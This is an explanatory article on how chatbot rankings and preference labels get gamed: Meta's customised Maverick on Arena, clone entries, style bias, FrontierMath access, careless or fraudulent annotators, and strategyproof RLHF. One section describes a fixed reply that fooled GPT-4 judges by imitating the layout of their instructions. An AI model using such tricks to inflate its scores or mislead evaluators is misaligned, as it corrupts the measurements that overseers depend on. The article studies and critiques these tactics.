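When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, it announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on Arena, as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison recorded. That score was enough for second place, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

Arena then published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version. The Decoder (2025) reported that its answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions.

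Arena soon ranked the public version too, and it came well behind the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to AINews' *Meta's Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark Rankings*. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of 101 models at its release, on an index that the research organisation calculates from many tests. The two rankings cover different models and abilities, but neither places the public model close to the top. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit", The Decoder reported.

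Luck in picking the best of many versions can explain a difference of a few places in the ranking at most. The two Mavericks probably differed mostly because Meta customised the answers of one version and released another.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) now requires any developer who wants a score before a model's public release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the public one. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. A model that Arena tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" label after release until it receives enough new votes. Arena also publishes a list of retired models.

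These rules would prevent another case like Maverick, but they do little to limit best-of-many selection, because developers may still test several versions privately and need not publish the scores of the ones they drop. A label also does little when a launch announcement quotes the score without it. Developers can still tune a chat model for Arena's voters, provided that they offer that model to the public.

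### Entering the same model twice

A developer can benefit from luck without private tests by publicly entering several nearly identical models. Each receives its own votes, and the developer can advertise whichever ranks highest. Hays and colleagues studied these copies, which they call clones. Fleisig and colleagues had added copies of a third model to hurt the rivals of the model being promoted.

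If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies of its model, its chance rises to 10/19, or 53%. Adding a copy also changes which opponents the other models meet, which can help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that with enough models and votes, the extra chance of winning outweighs any harm from the changed matchups for any model that has a realistic but uncertain chance of winning a ranking its developer cares about.

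They then simulated contests using Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. A single clone raised some models by about eight places on average in the rankings for coding, expert questions and long conversations, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes. The gains were much smaller in the main text ranking, which has more votes, and close to zero for the best and worst models.

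A proposed remedy, called You-Rank-We-Rank, makes each developer rank its own models in advance. A model then cannot score higher than any model its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies, A and B, and ranks A first. If the votes give A 1,040 points and B 1,060, the rule lowers B to 1,040. If the votes give A 1,060 and B 1,040, both scores stand. The developer's best score is always A's, so entering the second copy doesn't help, and Arena would not need to know which models are copies.

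In the simulations, developers gained almost nothing by submitting clones under this rule. The ranking also became more accurate, even when developers made moderate mistakes about their own models. But a developer whose best model is closed and second-best is open may have a reason to lie. An unlucky score for the closed model could push the open one out of first place among open models, so the developer might rank the open one higher. Applying the rule separately to each category removes that incentive, though it can put two models in a different order in different rankings. A developer could also enter clones one after another, placing each new one above the last until one got a lucky score. Hays and colleagues leave that problem unsolved.

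### Long answers, lists and bold type

The experimental Maverick's emoticons point to a weakness in the votes. People often choose between two long answers quickly and without checking the facts, so presentation can sway them. Surge AI complains that developers can game Arena by "bolding more aggressively". The company sells human evaluations of AI, so it has a commercial reason to criticise a free rival, but Arena had already found the effect in its own votes.

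In August 2024 Arena began correcting its scores for style. It added each answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold type to the Bradley–Terry calculation, which then estimates how much each feature affects votes and removes that effect from the models' scores. Suppose voters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, an advantage of ln(60/40), or 0.41. If model A always writes the longer answer and beats model B 64% of the time, the gap between their scores is ln(64/36), or 0.58. Subtracting 0.41 leaves 0.17, the gap if A had won 54% of the time.

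The correction covers only the features that Arena measures, so a developer could turn to flattery or emoticons instead. It can also take away deserved credit, because some answers are longer for a good reason and the calculation cannot fully separate length from quality. In May 2026, Arena used the same technique against two other biases it had found in votes cast partway through ordinary chats, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Since July 2026, Arena has ranked models by factual accuracy as well as preference, according to its *Product Changelog*. That addresses the problem more directly, because formatting does not change whether an answer is accurate.

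### A fixed reply that beat real models

Many developers use a language model as the judge because human votes are slow. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a "model" that ignores every question and always returns the same text can fool such a judge. The text imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, which confused the judge about what it was comparing. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark at the time, this fixed reply won 86.5% of its comparisons with answers from GPT-4 Turbo, even after a correction for length.

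This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the judge was a 2023 version of GPT-4 and developers have since moved to newer judges and benchmarks. Anyone who read a few of the replies would also have noticed the trick. Other biases are harder to notice, such as the preference for jargon and vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in reward models. Jenny Huang and colleagues found, however, that rankings based on AI judges' preferences were generally no more sensitive to the removal of a few votes than rankings based on human preferences.

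### A judge trained on Arena's votes

In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a score in under an hour. AutoEval takes real questions and another model's answers from the site, then has the new model answer the same questions. A reward model trained on millions of Arena users' votes is used to pick the better answer in each pair. The usual ranking calculation combines these picks with human votes on the other models. Arena labels the resulting score "AutoEval" and updates it when enough people have voted.

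Arena tested the method on models released after the reward model's training data ended. The automatic and human rankings had a correlation above 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the better one over 90% of the time. The reward model scores each answer separately and has no written instructions for a reply to imitate, so the fixed reply from 2024 should not work on it, although some other odd text might.

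The test cannot reveal a bias that the reward model shares with the voters. If people overrate confident answers, the reward model will learn to do the same, and the two rankings will agree. Arena's description of AutoEval also does not mention a safeguard against manipulated votes. Scattered false votes would probably have little effect among millions. But votes that consistently favour one model also favour its writing habits, which are distinctive enough for simple classifiers to recognise. A reward model could learn to prefer those habits and then give the same developer's next model too high an initial score. Honest votes would later correct that model's live score, but the manipulated votes could keep affecting the initial scores of new models until Arena retrained the reward model without them.

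A low-cost automated judge also makes selection easier. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool. A developer that could do this with 100 versions of its model would tend to pick the ones the reward model overrates, along with any that are truly better. Live votes would expose most of these errors, except where voters overrated the same versions.

Developers can use votes to train products as well as judges. In October 2026 Arena reported that it had used five million votes on images, along with written criteria, to train existing image models further. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place in Arena's live ranking of image generators. The votes behind that ranking were presumably genuine, so people did prefer the new images. The result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the votes used in training and how much from the written criteria.

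### Is this just product development?

LMArena argues that helping developers find their best models "is a good thing". This is a strong argument because a vote records what somebody thought of an answer to their own question, so a company that trains its chatbot to win votes may be making one that people like. On this view, the image models that Arena trained improved in the way that matters.

When a developer publishes the best of 27 scores, part of that score reflects luck, which the argument does not cover because customers get nothing from it. The argument also does not cover Maverick, because customers could not download the model that voters had liked.

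It is also weaker where Arena's users differ from a product's customers. Singh and colleagues say that software developers are overrepresented among the site's users, and that a set of 33,000 Arena conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents. A company that tunes a legal assistant to win these votes may make it worse at reading contracts. The small fall in MMLU scores is consistent with such a trade-off, but a multiple-choice test of knowledge is a poor measure of whether people enjoy using a chatbot, so it cannot settle the question. Tuning to votes seems legitimate when the developer sells the same model it entered and does not present its rank as proof of abilities the voters never tested.

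### Why nobody can afford to stop

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, also say that tuning a model for a benchmark need not be cheating. They model it as a competition among developers who each want a higher rank. Every model has a true quality, and its developer can raise its score through extra training for the benchmark, at a cost. If all the developers start with no such training, the one at rank r gains by overtaking the one above when

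cost of overtaking < reward at rank r − 1 − reward at rank r

Suppose first place is worth $1 million more than second, and the weaker of two developers can overtake the stronger by spending $200,000 on tuning. The stronger developer then regains the lead with a little tuning of its own. The weaker one has wasted its $200,000 and would do better to stop. Once it stops, the stronger one can save money by stopping too, which lets the weaker one overtake again. Chen and colleagues prove that the competition has no stable outcome if even one pair of developers next to each other in the ranking is in this position. If no pair is, nobody tunes and the ranking follows true quality, so close races encourage the most tuning.

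Their remedy, which Zhang, Hardt and another colleague had proposed in 2025, is to train every model on the same benchmark-specific data before testing it. Extra training helps less and less as it accumulates, so gaining an advantage after this shared preparation takes much more training. The team tried it with five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on a test of identifying what pronouns refer to. Without shared preparation, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the order of two models. After 3,000 shared steps, the team estimated that it would take 384,668. They got that figure by extending a fitted curve far beyond the 3,000 steps they measured, so only its rough size is meaningful. Many companies would also refuse to let an outsider retrain their best models.

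In a blog discussion, Reiter (2025), who studies computer-generated text, suggested, admittedly cynically, that the problem persists because the research community wants numbers and doesn't really care whether they predict usefulness.

### Hidden tests and FrontierMath

Another remedy is to hide the choice of test from developers. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models an evaluator who knows only some of the abilities that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tests, a developer will train for those and neglect the rest. If the evaluator secretly picks one test at random, the developer's best choice is to do well on average across everything it thinks might come up, which can include abilities the evaluator has never thought of testing.

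A single random test gives a noisy score. Using four times as many tests roughly halves the random error, but it also reveals four times as many to developers in each round. Over time, developers learn what the evaluator tends to ask and train for that. Truong and colleagues show in simulations that evaluators can limit the damage by regularly adding tests for abilities they had missed. Another drawback of keeping tests secret is that outsiders can't check them.

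The remedy also fails if one developer can see the hidden tests. Truong and colleagues mention that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work.

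Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. The public version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but both the model and the set of problems had changed by then, so the lower score does not show cheating. Epoch AI has since withheld the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. If an OpenAI model did much worse on those 50 than on equally hard problems whose solutions the company had, there would be reason to suspect that the solutions had influenced its training.

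## Careless and fraudulent labels from paid annotators

Developers also pay workers for preference labels and written answers. A few of these workers have a stake in how the model turns out, but most just want to earn money, and reading two long answers carefully takes far longer than clicking on one without reading them.

### From laboratory to contractor

AI laboratories buy much of this work from data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit the contractors. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on its workers. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Tech Policy Press notes that large technology companies usually don't disclose which vendors they use.

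凤凰网 describes a contractor it calls Katya, who turned to Mercor after AI had automated much of her work in marketing. An advertisement had promised at least $45 an hour. An AI program interviewed her, and she had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. She then joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and detailed criteria for grading them. Other workers reviewed their work. Nobody told her whose model she was training.

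On an OpenAI project called Lily, contractors read a real user's conversation with ChatGPT, summarise what the user wanted, and then rate and criticise several possible answers. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes this process from internal documents. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers. Some assignments reportedly pay more than $50 an hour (International Business Times Australia, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*).

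Other annotators earn much less. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) paid people on Prolific, a site for surveys and small online jobs, the site's recommended rate of $12 an hour. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, sets pay according to local wages in each country. It also checks workers' identities and monitors their screens. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about this in Europe in October 2026. Scale AI rejected the complaints, saying it discloses its practices and workers agree to them. Regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

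### Why effort is hard to see

Workers paid per task earn more by working faster. At $1 per summary, a worker who spends four minutes writing each one earns $15 an hour, while one who has a chatbot produce it in one minute earns $60.

Hourly pay can have the same effect if the vendor limits the time for each task. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time allowed and withheld pay for tasks that ran over, so she could lose money by reading carefully.

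A preference label contains almost no evidence of effort. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, give a simple formula for this, which they devised for unpaid users but which fits paid workers as well. Suppose that a worker pays attention to a share η of the comparisons and tosses a coin for the rest. If attentive people choose answer A with probability p, the worker chooses it with probability

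1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

Suppose all attentive people prefer A. A worker who pays attention only 20% of the time, and guesses at random the rest of the time, will choose A 60% of the time. So will a fully attentive worker when attentive people are split 60 to 40. The buyer cannot tell from this rate whether the worker was careless or the comparisons were hard.

### Honest people who defend the wrong choice

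Asking workers to explain their choices does not solve this problem. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people on Prolific compare pairs of chatbot answers and justify each choice. Four times per person, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps.

One participant had picked an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. When people didn't notice a swap, their justifications were about as long as those for answers people had actually chosen, and took about as long to write. A buyer therefore can't treat a plausible explanation as proof that an annotator chose carefully.

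Real labelling projects don't swap people's answers, so the 91% is not an error rate for their labels. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is a more direct sign of unreliability, since coin tosses would have agreed about 50% of the time. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in taste, and the dataset's own researchers had agreed with its annotators only 63% of the time. When honest people disagree this often, it is hard to detect annotators who cheat by clicking at random.

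Wu also trained reward models on labels after deliberately reversing some of them. The average gap between the scores of winning and losing answers halved in a small model when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and in a larger one when about 33% were. A random click is wrong half of the time, so random clicks on about a third of the comparisons would have the same effect on the small model.

Developers could easily miss the damage, because reversing 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of labels on the closest comparisons nearly destroyed the model's ability to tell good answers from bad, while reversing the 30% on the clearest ones did much less harm. Carelessness is therefore especially damaging on close comparisons, which take the most effort to judge.

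### Machine-written work

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 each to summarise medical abstracts for their study *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. An ordinary AI detector had caught only six of ten test summaries, so they trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. It was 99% accurate in tests and classified 21 of the workers' 46 summaries as AI-written, or 15 with a stricter threshold, which gives the study's estimate of 33% to 46%.

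Keystroke records supported the result. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. But the sample was small, and the researchers had chosen a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a more recent 2025 finding that 34% of participants on Prolific said they used AI to answer open-ended questions. The true share may be higher, since some people won't admit it. Neither figure covers preference labels, where the worker may submit only a click and leave no text to examine.

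The best evidence about workers for a leading laboratory is *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Some of these projects can involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said it immediately removes workers once it confirms they have used AI for a task. Three anonymous interviews can't establish how common the practice is.

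The documents tell reviewers not to use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable. Instead, reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

### Spam at Scale AI

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 report in the magazine *Inc.* on internal documents from Scale AI. The documents concern "Bulba Experts", a project that was supposed to hire specialists to train Google's AI. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the project with gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. A former manager said that nobody checked whether contributors had the required degrees, and that the company once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team.

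Former contractors said that many spammers got paid, and that some who were removed came back by using software to hide their location. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents show that Scale AI had a serious spam problem, but they don't show how much of the spam got into Google's training data.

### Accounts for sale

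A contractor's record of good work is useful only if the same person keeps using the account. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade in accounts on Outlier and similar platforms. The trade exists largely because Outlier pays more in rich countries. Workers elsewhere can buy an account registered in a rich country, or use somebody else's and split the pay.

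One man in the trade, who had a Kenyan phone number, tried to open an account with a reporter's Spanish number and identity. He used a residential proxy, which made him appear to be connecting from a home in Spain. He said he got ten such accounts ready for work every day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo identification.

One seller offered the reporters an Indian account for $25. Another wanted $70 for an account that he said paid $35 an hour, but once paid, he demanded $30 more, then another $50, and never handed over the account. The reporters also advertised for someone to work on an account in return for 40% of its earnings. A Kenyan who replied said that the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%.

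The people who do this work may be competent, and one applicant described himself as an expert in mathematics. But the buyer no longer knows who is labelling its data. It might wrongly think it has bought a Canadian's preferences, or judge a new worker by the previous worker's test results.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies identities and deactivates suspicious accounts. One man who ran a team of workers complained that it had blocked 40 of his accounts. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta then removed about 40 groups and pieces of content.

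### The workers' side

The workers have good reasons to complain about how vendors treat them. Vermes's *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* cites a study led by the labour researcher Tim Newman, in which about 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills. In research by the Communications Workers of America, a union, 22% said they had experienced homelessness.

Annotators' income can be unsteady even when the hourly rate is good. Katya's project stopped two days after she started, and managers cancelled it a few days later. Mercor then offered her another job, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that workers filed three class actions against Mercor in just over six months over its use of independent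 contractors. Some workers also accused Mercor of dismissing them and then offering them a different project at a much lower rate.

Poor instructions can also lead workers to misunderstand a task and produce the same bad labels as workers who ignore it. The specialist interviewed by bianet described her training as isolating and lacking in human guidance.

Vendors also ban honest people. Scale AI's records included contractors it had "mistakenly banned", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which draws on a Business Insider investigation. Some of Scale's memos on the Google project called for excluding workers from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Reviewers on OpenAI projects must not tell workers why they suspect them of using AI, since that would help cheats hide it. The rule makes sense for security, but it leaves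 an honest worker who writes quickly and often uses dashes with no way to answer the accusation.

### Test questions

The simplest check is to mix in questions whose answers the buyer already knows. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested new annotators on four examples on which earlier annotators had strongly agreed. On a test of four two-option questions, someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of a perfect score. But a careful worker who is right 80% of the time has only a 41% chance, so a buyer who required a perfect score would reject most such workers.

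Using only easy test questions protects these workers, but chatbots can easily answer such questions too. The test therefore misses people who copy their answers from an AI model, though it still catches those who click at random.

Checking is also expensive, because buyers pay for work they throw away. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people interpret the word "they", had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 per 100 from local students in a pilot.

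### Agreement and error rates

A buyer can also give several workers the same question and look for those who often disagree with the rest. This doesn't require known answers, but it can penalise honest workers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers labelled texts from political and social research and disagreed more on the ambiguous ones. They agreed with the original human coders less than AI models did. A worker who secretly copied an AI model's answers might therefore have looked more reliable than an honest one.

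Dawid and Skene's 1979 statistical method improves on simple agreement by estimating each worker's error rate. It starts with a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority's choice on each question. It then calculates how often each worker gives each possible answer when a particular answer is right. It revises the answers, giving more weight to workers with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

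If labels A and B are correct equally often and workers make independent mistakes, a worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. A worker who is right 60% of the time gets ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, so one 90% worker can outvote five 60% workers. A worker who always answers A gets zero weight, because their answer is the same whichever label is correct.

This method fails when many workers make the same mistakes. If most of them copy one AI model, the method can treat the model's answers as correct and assign honest workers high error rates. It also needs several labels per question, but developers often collect only one for each pair of chatbot answers.

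### Paying for informative agreement

Peer prediction rewards workers according to how well their answers match or predict other people's, so the buyer doesn't need to know the right answers. Paying for agreement alone would be a mistake, because everyone could earn the maximum by always answering A. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve this by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway:

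payment = agreement on the same task − agreement across different tasks

The buyer calculates the second term by comparing one worker's answer to one question with the other worker's answer to a different question. If both workers always answer A, they agree every time in both comparisons and earn 1 − 1 = 0.

Suppose that answers A and B are each correct for half of the questions, and that two workers independently choose the correct answer 80% of the time. On the same question, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. Across different questions, they agree half of the time. Each therefore earns an average of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If one of them starts guessing, both averages fall to zero.

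Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, in their model, careful and honest work by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to change. No other equilibrium pays more. Under some earlier methods, workers could earn more by all giving the same answer without looking at the task.

The buyer must still make the payments large enough. If careful reading takes $1 worth of a worker's time per question, 0.18 points must be worth more than $1, so each point must be worth at least $5.56. The reward shrinks when one answer is usually right. If A is right 90% of the time, the same two workers earn an average of only about 0.065 points, and each point must be worth over $15.

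Another problem for preference labels is that Dasgupta and Ghosh assume each question has a right answer, but two people can honestly prefer different poems. Under this rule, someone with unusual taste would tend to earn less, even after reading every poem carefully, and would have a reason to report what other people probably like.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts peer prediction to AI models. A model's answer scores well if it helps a judge predict other models' answers. Developers can use that score to evaluate or train the model.

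### Collusion and copied answers

Workers can collude by agreeing on a rule, even if they don't know whose answers the buyer will compare with theirs. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that not knowing this prevents collusion, but if everyone in a chat group always picks the longer answer, any two of them will agree on every question they share. The table shows average payments when A and B are right equally often, each is the longer answer half of the time, and an AI model gives the same answer in 95% of repeated attempts (an invented figure).

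| What both workers do | Agreement on the same task | Agreement across different tasks | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Guess | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Read carefully and are right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Pick the longer answer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Copy the same AI model | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Colluding and copying both pay more than twice as much as careful reading and take less work. Someone who controls 40 accounts could collude without a chat group, because the buyer might compare two of that person's own accounts. Workers who use the same AI model don't have to coordinate, or even know that the others are cheating.

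Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a remedy for answers copied from an AI model. The buyer has a model answer the same questions and groups the questions by its answers. Within each group, the buyer calculates how often two workers agree on the same question, minus how often their answers match across different questions. Two workers who copied that model exactly both answered A throughout the group where it chose A, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0 there. Workers who did the task themselves can still earn something by agreeing on cases the model got wrong.

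The researchers tested this on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers labelled by workers on Prolific. They replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. The new method gave a randomly chosen real worker a higher score than a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time. The figure was 70% for a later version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's method and 68% for estimates of workers' error rates. In the worst tenth of trials, both older methods fell below 50%, so a vendor that banned the lowest scorers would have tended to ban honest workers.

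The method works best when the buyer uses the same AI model as the cheats. If the cheats use a different model, their answers can still agree in ways the buyer's model doesn't account for. The method also can't reliably catch workers who read the answers and then combine their own judgment with an AI model's. Careful workers earn money only for agreement that the buyer's model can't predict, so their scores will probably shrink as models get better at predicting what people prefer.

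## Annotators who misreport to steer a model

Most annotators who cheat want the same pay for less work. But an annotator might also care how the finished model answers, perhaps because they own shares in a company the model could recommend. Such a person would read every answer carefully and then lie about which was better.

Suppose five people state how strongly a model should favour a product, and their true views are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. If the developer averages the reports, the result is 4.6. The person who wants 9 can report 31, which makes the average exactly 9. The person who wants 2 could then report −33 to bring it down to 2, and soon the reports would no longer reflect anyone's true views. A scale from 0 to 10 limits how far one person can move the average, but it doesn't remove the incentive to misreport, since reporting 10 instead of 9 still raises the average from 4.6 to 4.8.

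If the developer takes the median instead, the result is 4, and it stays at 4 when the last person reports 31. Any report above 4 has the same effect, and a report below 4 would pull the result further from what that person wants. If everyone prefers results closer to their own number, nobody can gain by lying. However, the median ignores how far the other reports are from it, even when they are honest.

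### Strong preferences from simple clicks

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the same problem in models trained on preference labels. They describe each answer by a list of features, such as its accuracy or how often it mentions a brand. Each annotator has a weight for every feature, positive if they like it and negative if they dislike it. An answer's value to an annotator is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that annotator's weight. The developer wants the model whose answers have the highest average value across annotators.

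Annotators label a fixed set of answer pairs, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. An annotator who lies picks a false set of weights and labels every pair as a person with those weights would. A training method is strategyproof if, whatever the other annotators do, no annotator can expect lying to produce a better model, judged by their true weights.

It takes many clicks to show how strongly an annotator feels. Suppose one answer is better than another by one unit of accuracy. An annotator whose weight on accuracy is 1 will pick it about 73% of the time, while one whose weight is 10 will pick it more than 99.99% of the time. An annotator can therefore exaggerate a preference by choosing in line with it every time.

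### How one annotator can ruin a model

In one of the paper's examples, the first of two annotators cares only about one feature, say detail, and the second only about another, say warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both. Answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. A's total value to the two annotators is 1 and B's is 0.75, so a method that maximises total value chooses A. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which gives the first annotator 0.75 instead of 0.5. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to maximise value for the least satisfied annotator.

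A lie can do far more damage than the annotator gains from it. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method that estimates each annotator's weights and adds them up. The following numbers illustrate the proof.

Ten annotators each give accuracy a weight of 1. An eleventh cares only about mentions of a particular kettle, also with a weight of 1. The method accepts weights of up to 10. There are two possible models. The first model's answers score 0.9999 on accuracy and zero on everything else. The second model's answers score zero on accuracy, 0.01 on kettle mentions and 0.99995 on emoticons, which nobody cares about. The first model has a total value of 9.999 and the second 0.01.

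The eleventh annotator pretends to care only about emoticons, with a weight of 10. This raises the second model's apparent total to 9.9995, so it narrowly wins. The annotator gains 0.01 by lying, and the others lose everything. Reducing the 0.01 can make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad, even with unlimited labels.

The attack depends on the liar claiming a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. If the ten honest annotators also had weights of 10, the accurate model would win by about 100 to 10.

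### The price of guaranteed honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any training method that never rewards annotators for lying must sometimes produce a very poor model. With k annotators, such a method can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable welfare, meaning the average value of the model's answers.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. Suppose four people vote for A, three for B and two for C, and C's supporters like A least. C's supporters can do better by voting for B, which then wins five to four. Under the theorem, every voting rule with at least three possible winners creates some opportunity like this, unless it always follows the same voter, called a dictator.

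Any election can be turned into a training problem in which the voters are annotators and the candidates are answers. Each answer is worth 1 to the annotators who rank it first, slightly less than 1 to those who rank it second and almost nothing to the rest. A strategyproof training method, under which no annotator can gain by misreporting, would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either always follow one annotator's preferences or only ever choose between two answers.

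Letting one annotator dictate the answer can fail badly. Suppose the dictator likes A best and B almost as much, while nine other annotators like B best and think A is worthless. If each annotator's favorite is worth 1 to them, the dictator's choice has a total value of 1, while B would have had nearly 10. A method that considers only two answers also fails badly whenever everybody wants a third.

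Choosing a dictator at random doesn't improve the guarantee. Ten people might each have a different favourite while all liking the same second choice almost as much. Whoever is drawn, their favourite is worth about 1 in total across the ten people, while the shared second choice would have been worth nearly 10.

The bound describes the worst case, and results may be much better with real preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that lets a randomly drawn annotator decide each question. Annotators gain nothing by lying, because their answers matter only when they are the one deciding. In theory, the rule's welfare losses have no limit, for example when a few people feel very strongly and the majority slightly prefers the opposite. The team also applied the rule to people's choices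 about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In all four, it lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare, because the preferences did not fit the worst-case pattern.

### Ordinary RLHF as a lottery

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels, already resembles this lottery. In their model, the trained system has the same average effect as asking a randomly drawn annotator each time. If annotators always picked the answer they valued more, nobody could gain by lying.

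Annotators can still exaggerate, because honest choices vary. Someone who would honestly pick the more accurate answer 73% of the time can pick it every time. But if that person supplies one label in eleven, the overall share of labels for accurate answers rises by only about 2.5 percentage points. Pooling labels therefore limits one annotator's influence much more than adding up estimated weights does.

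This result depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the chatbot chooses between two answers with the probabilities the reward model implies, so a lie about any pair can leave the liar worse off. If the chatbot always gave the top-scoring answer, pooled labels would act like a Borda count, and an annotator could gain by falsely ranking a favourite's closest rival low. Real training falls between these cases. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harder a developer optimises, the more a small gap between two scores changes the model's behaviour.

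### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that applies the median to annotators' estimated weights. It has five steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that person's labels alone.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each person, since a limited number of labels can't determine them exactly.
3. For every combination of plausible weights, take the median weight of each feature separately.
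4. Score each possible model by its lowest value under any of these medians.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

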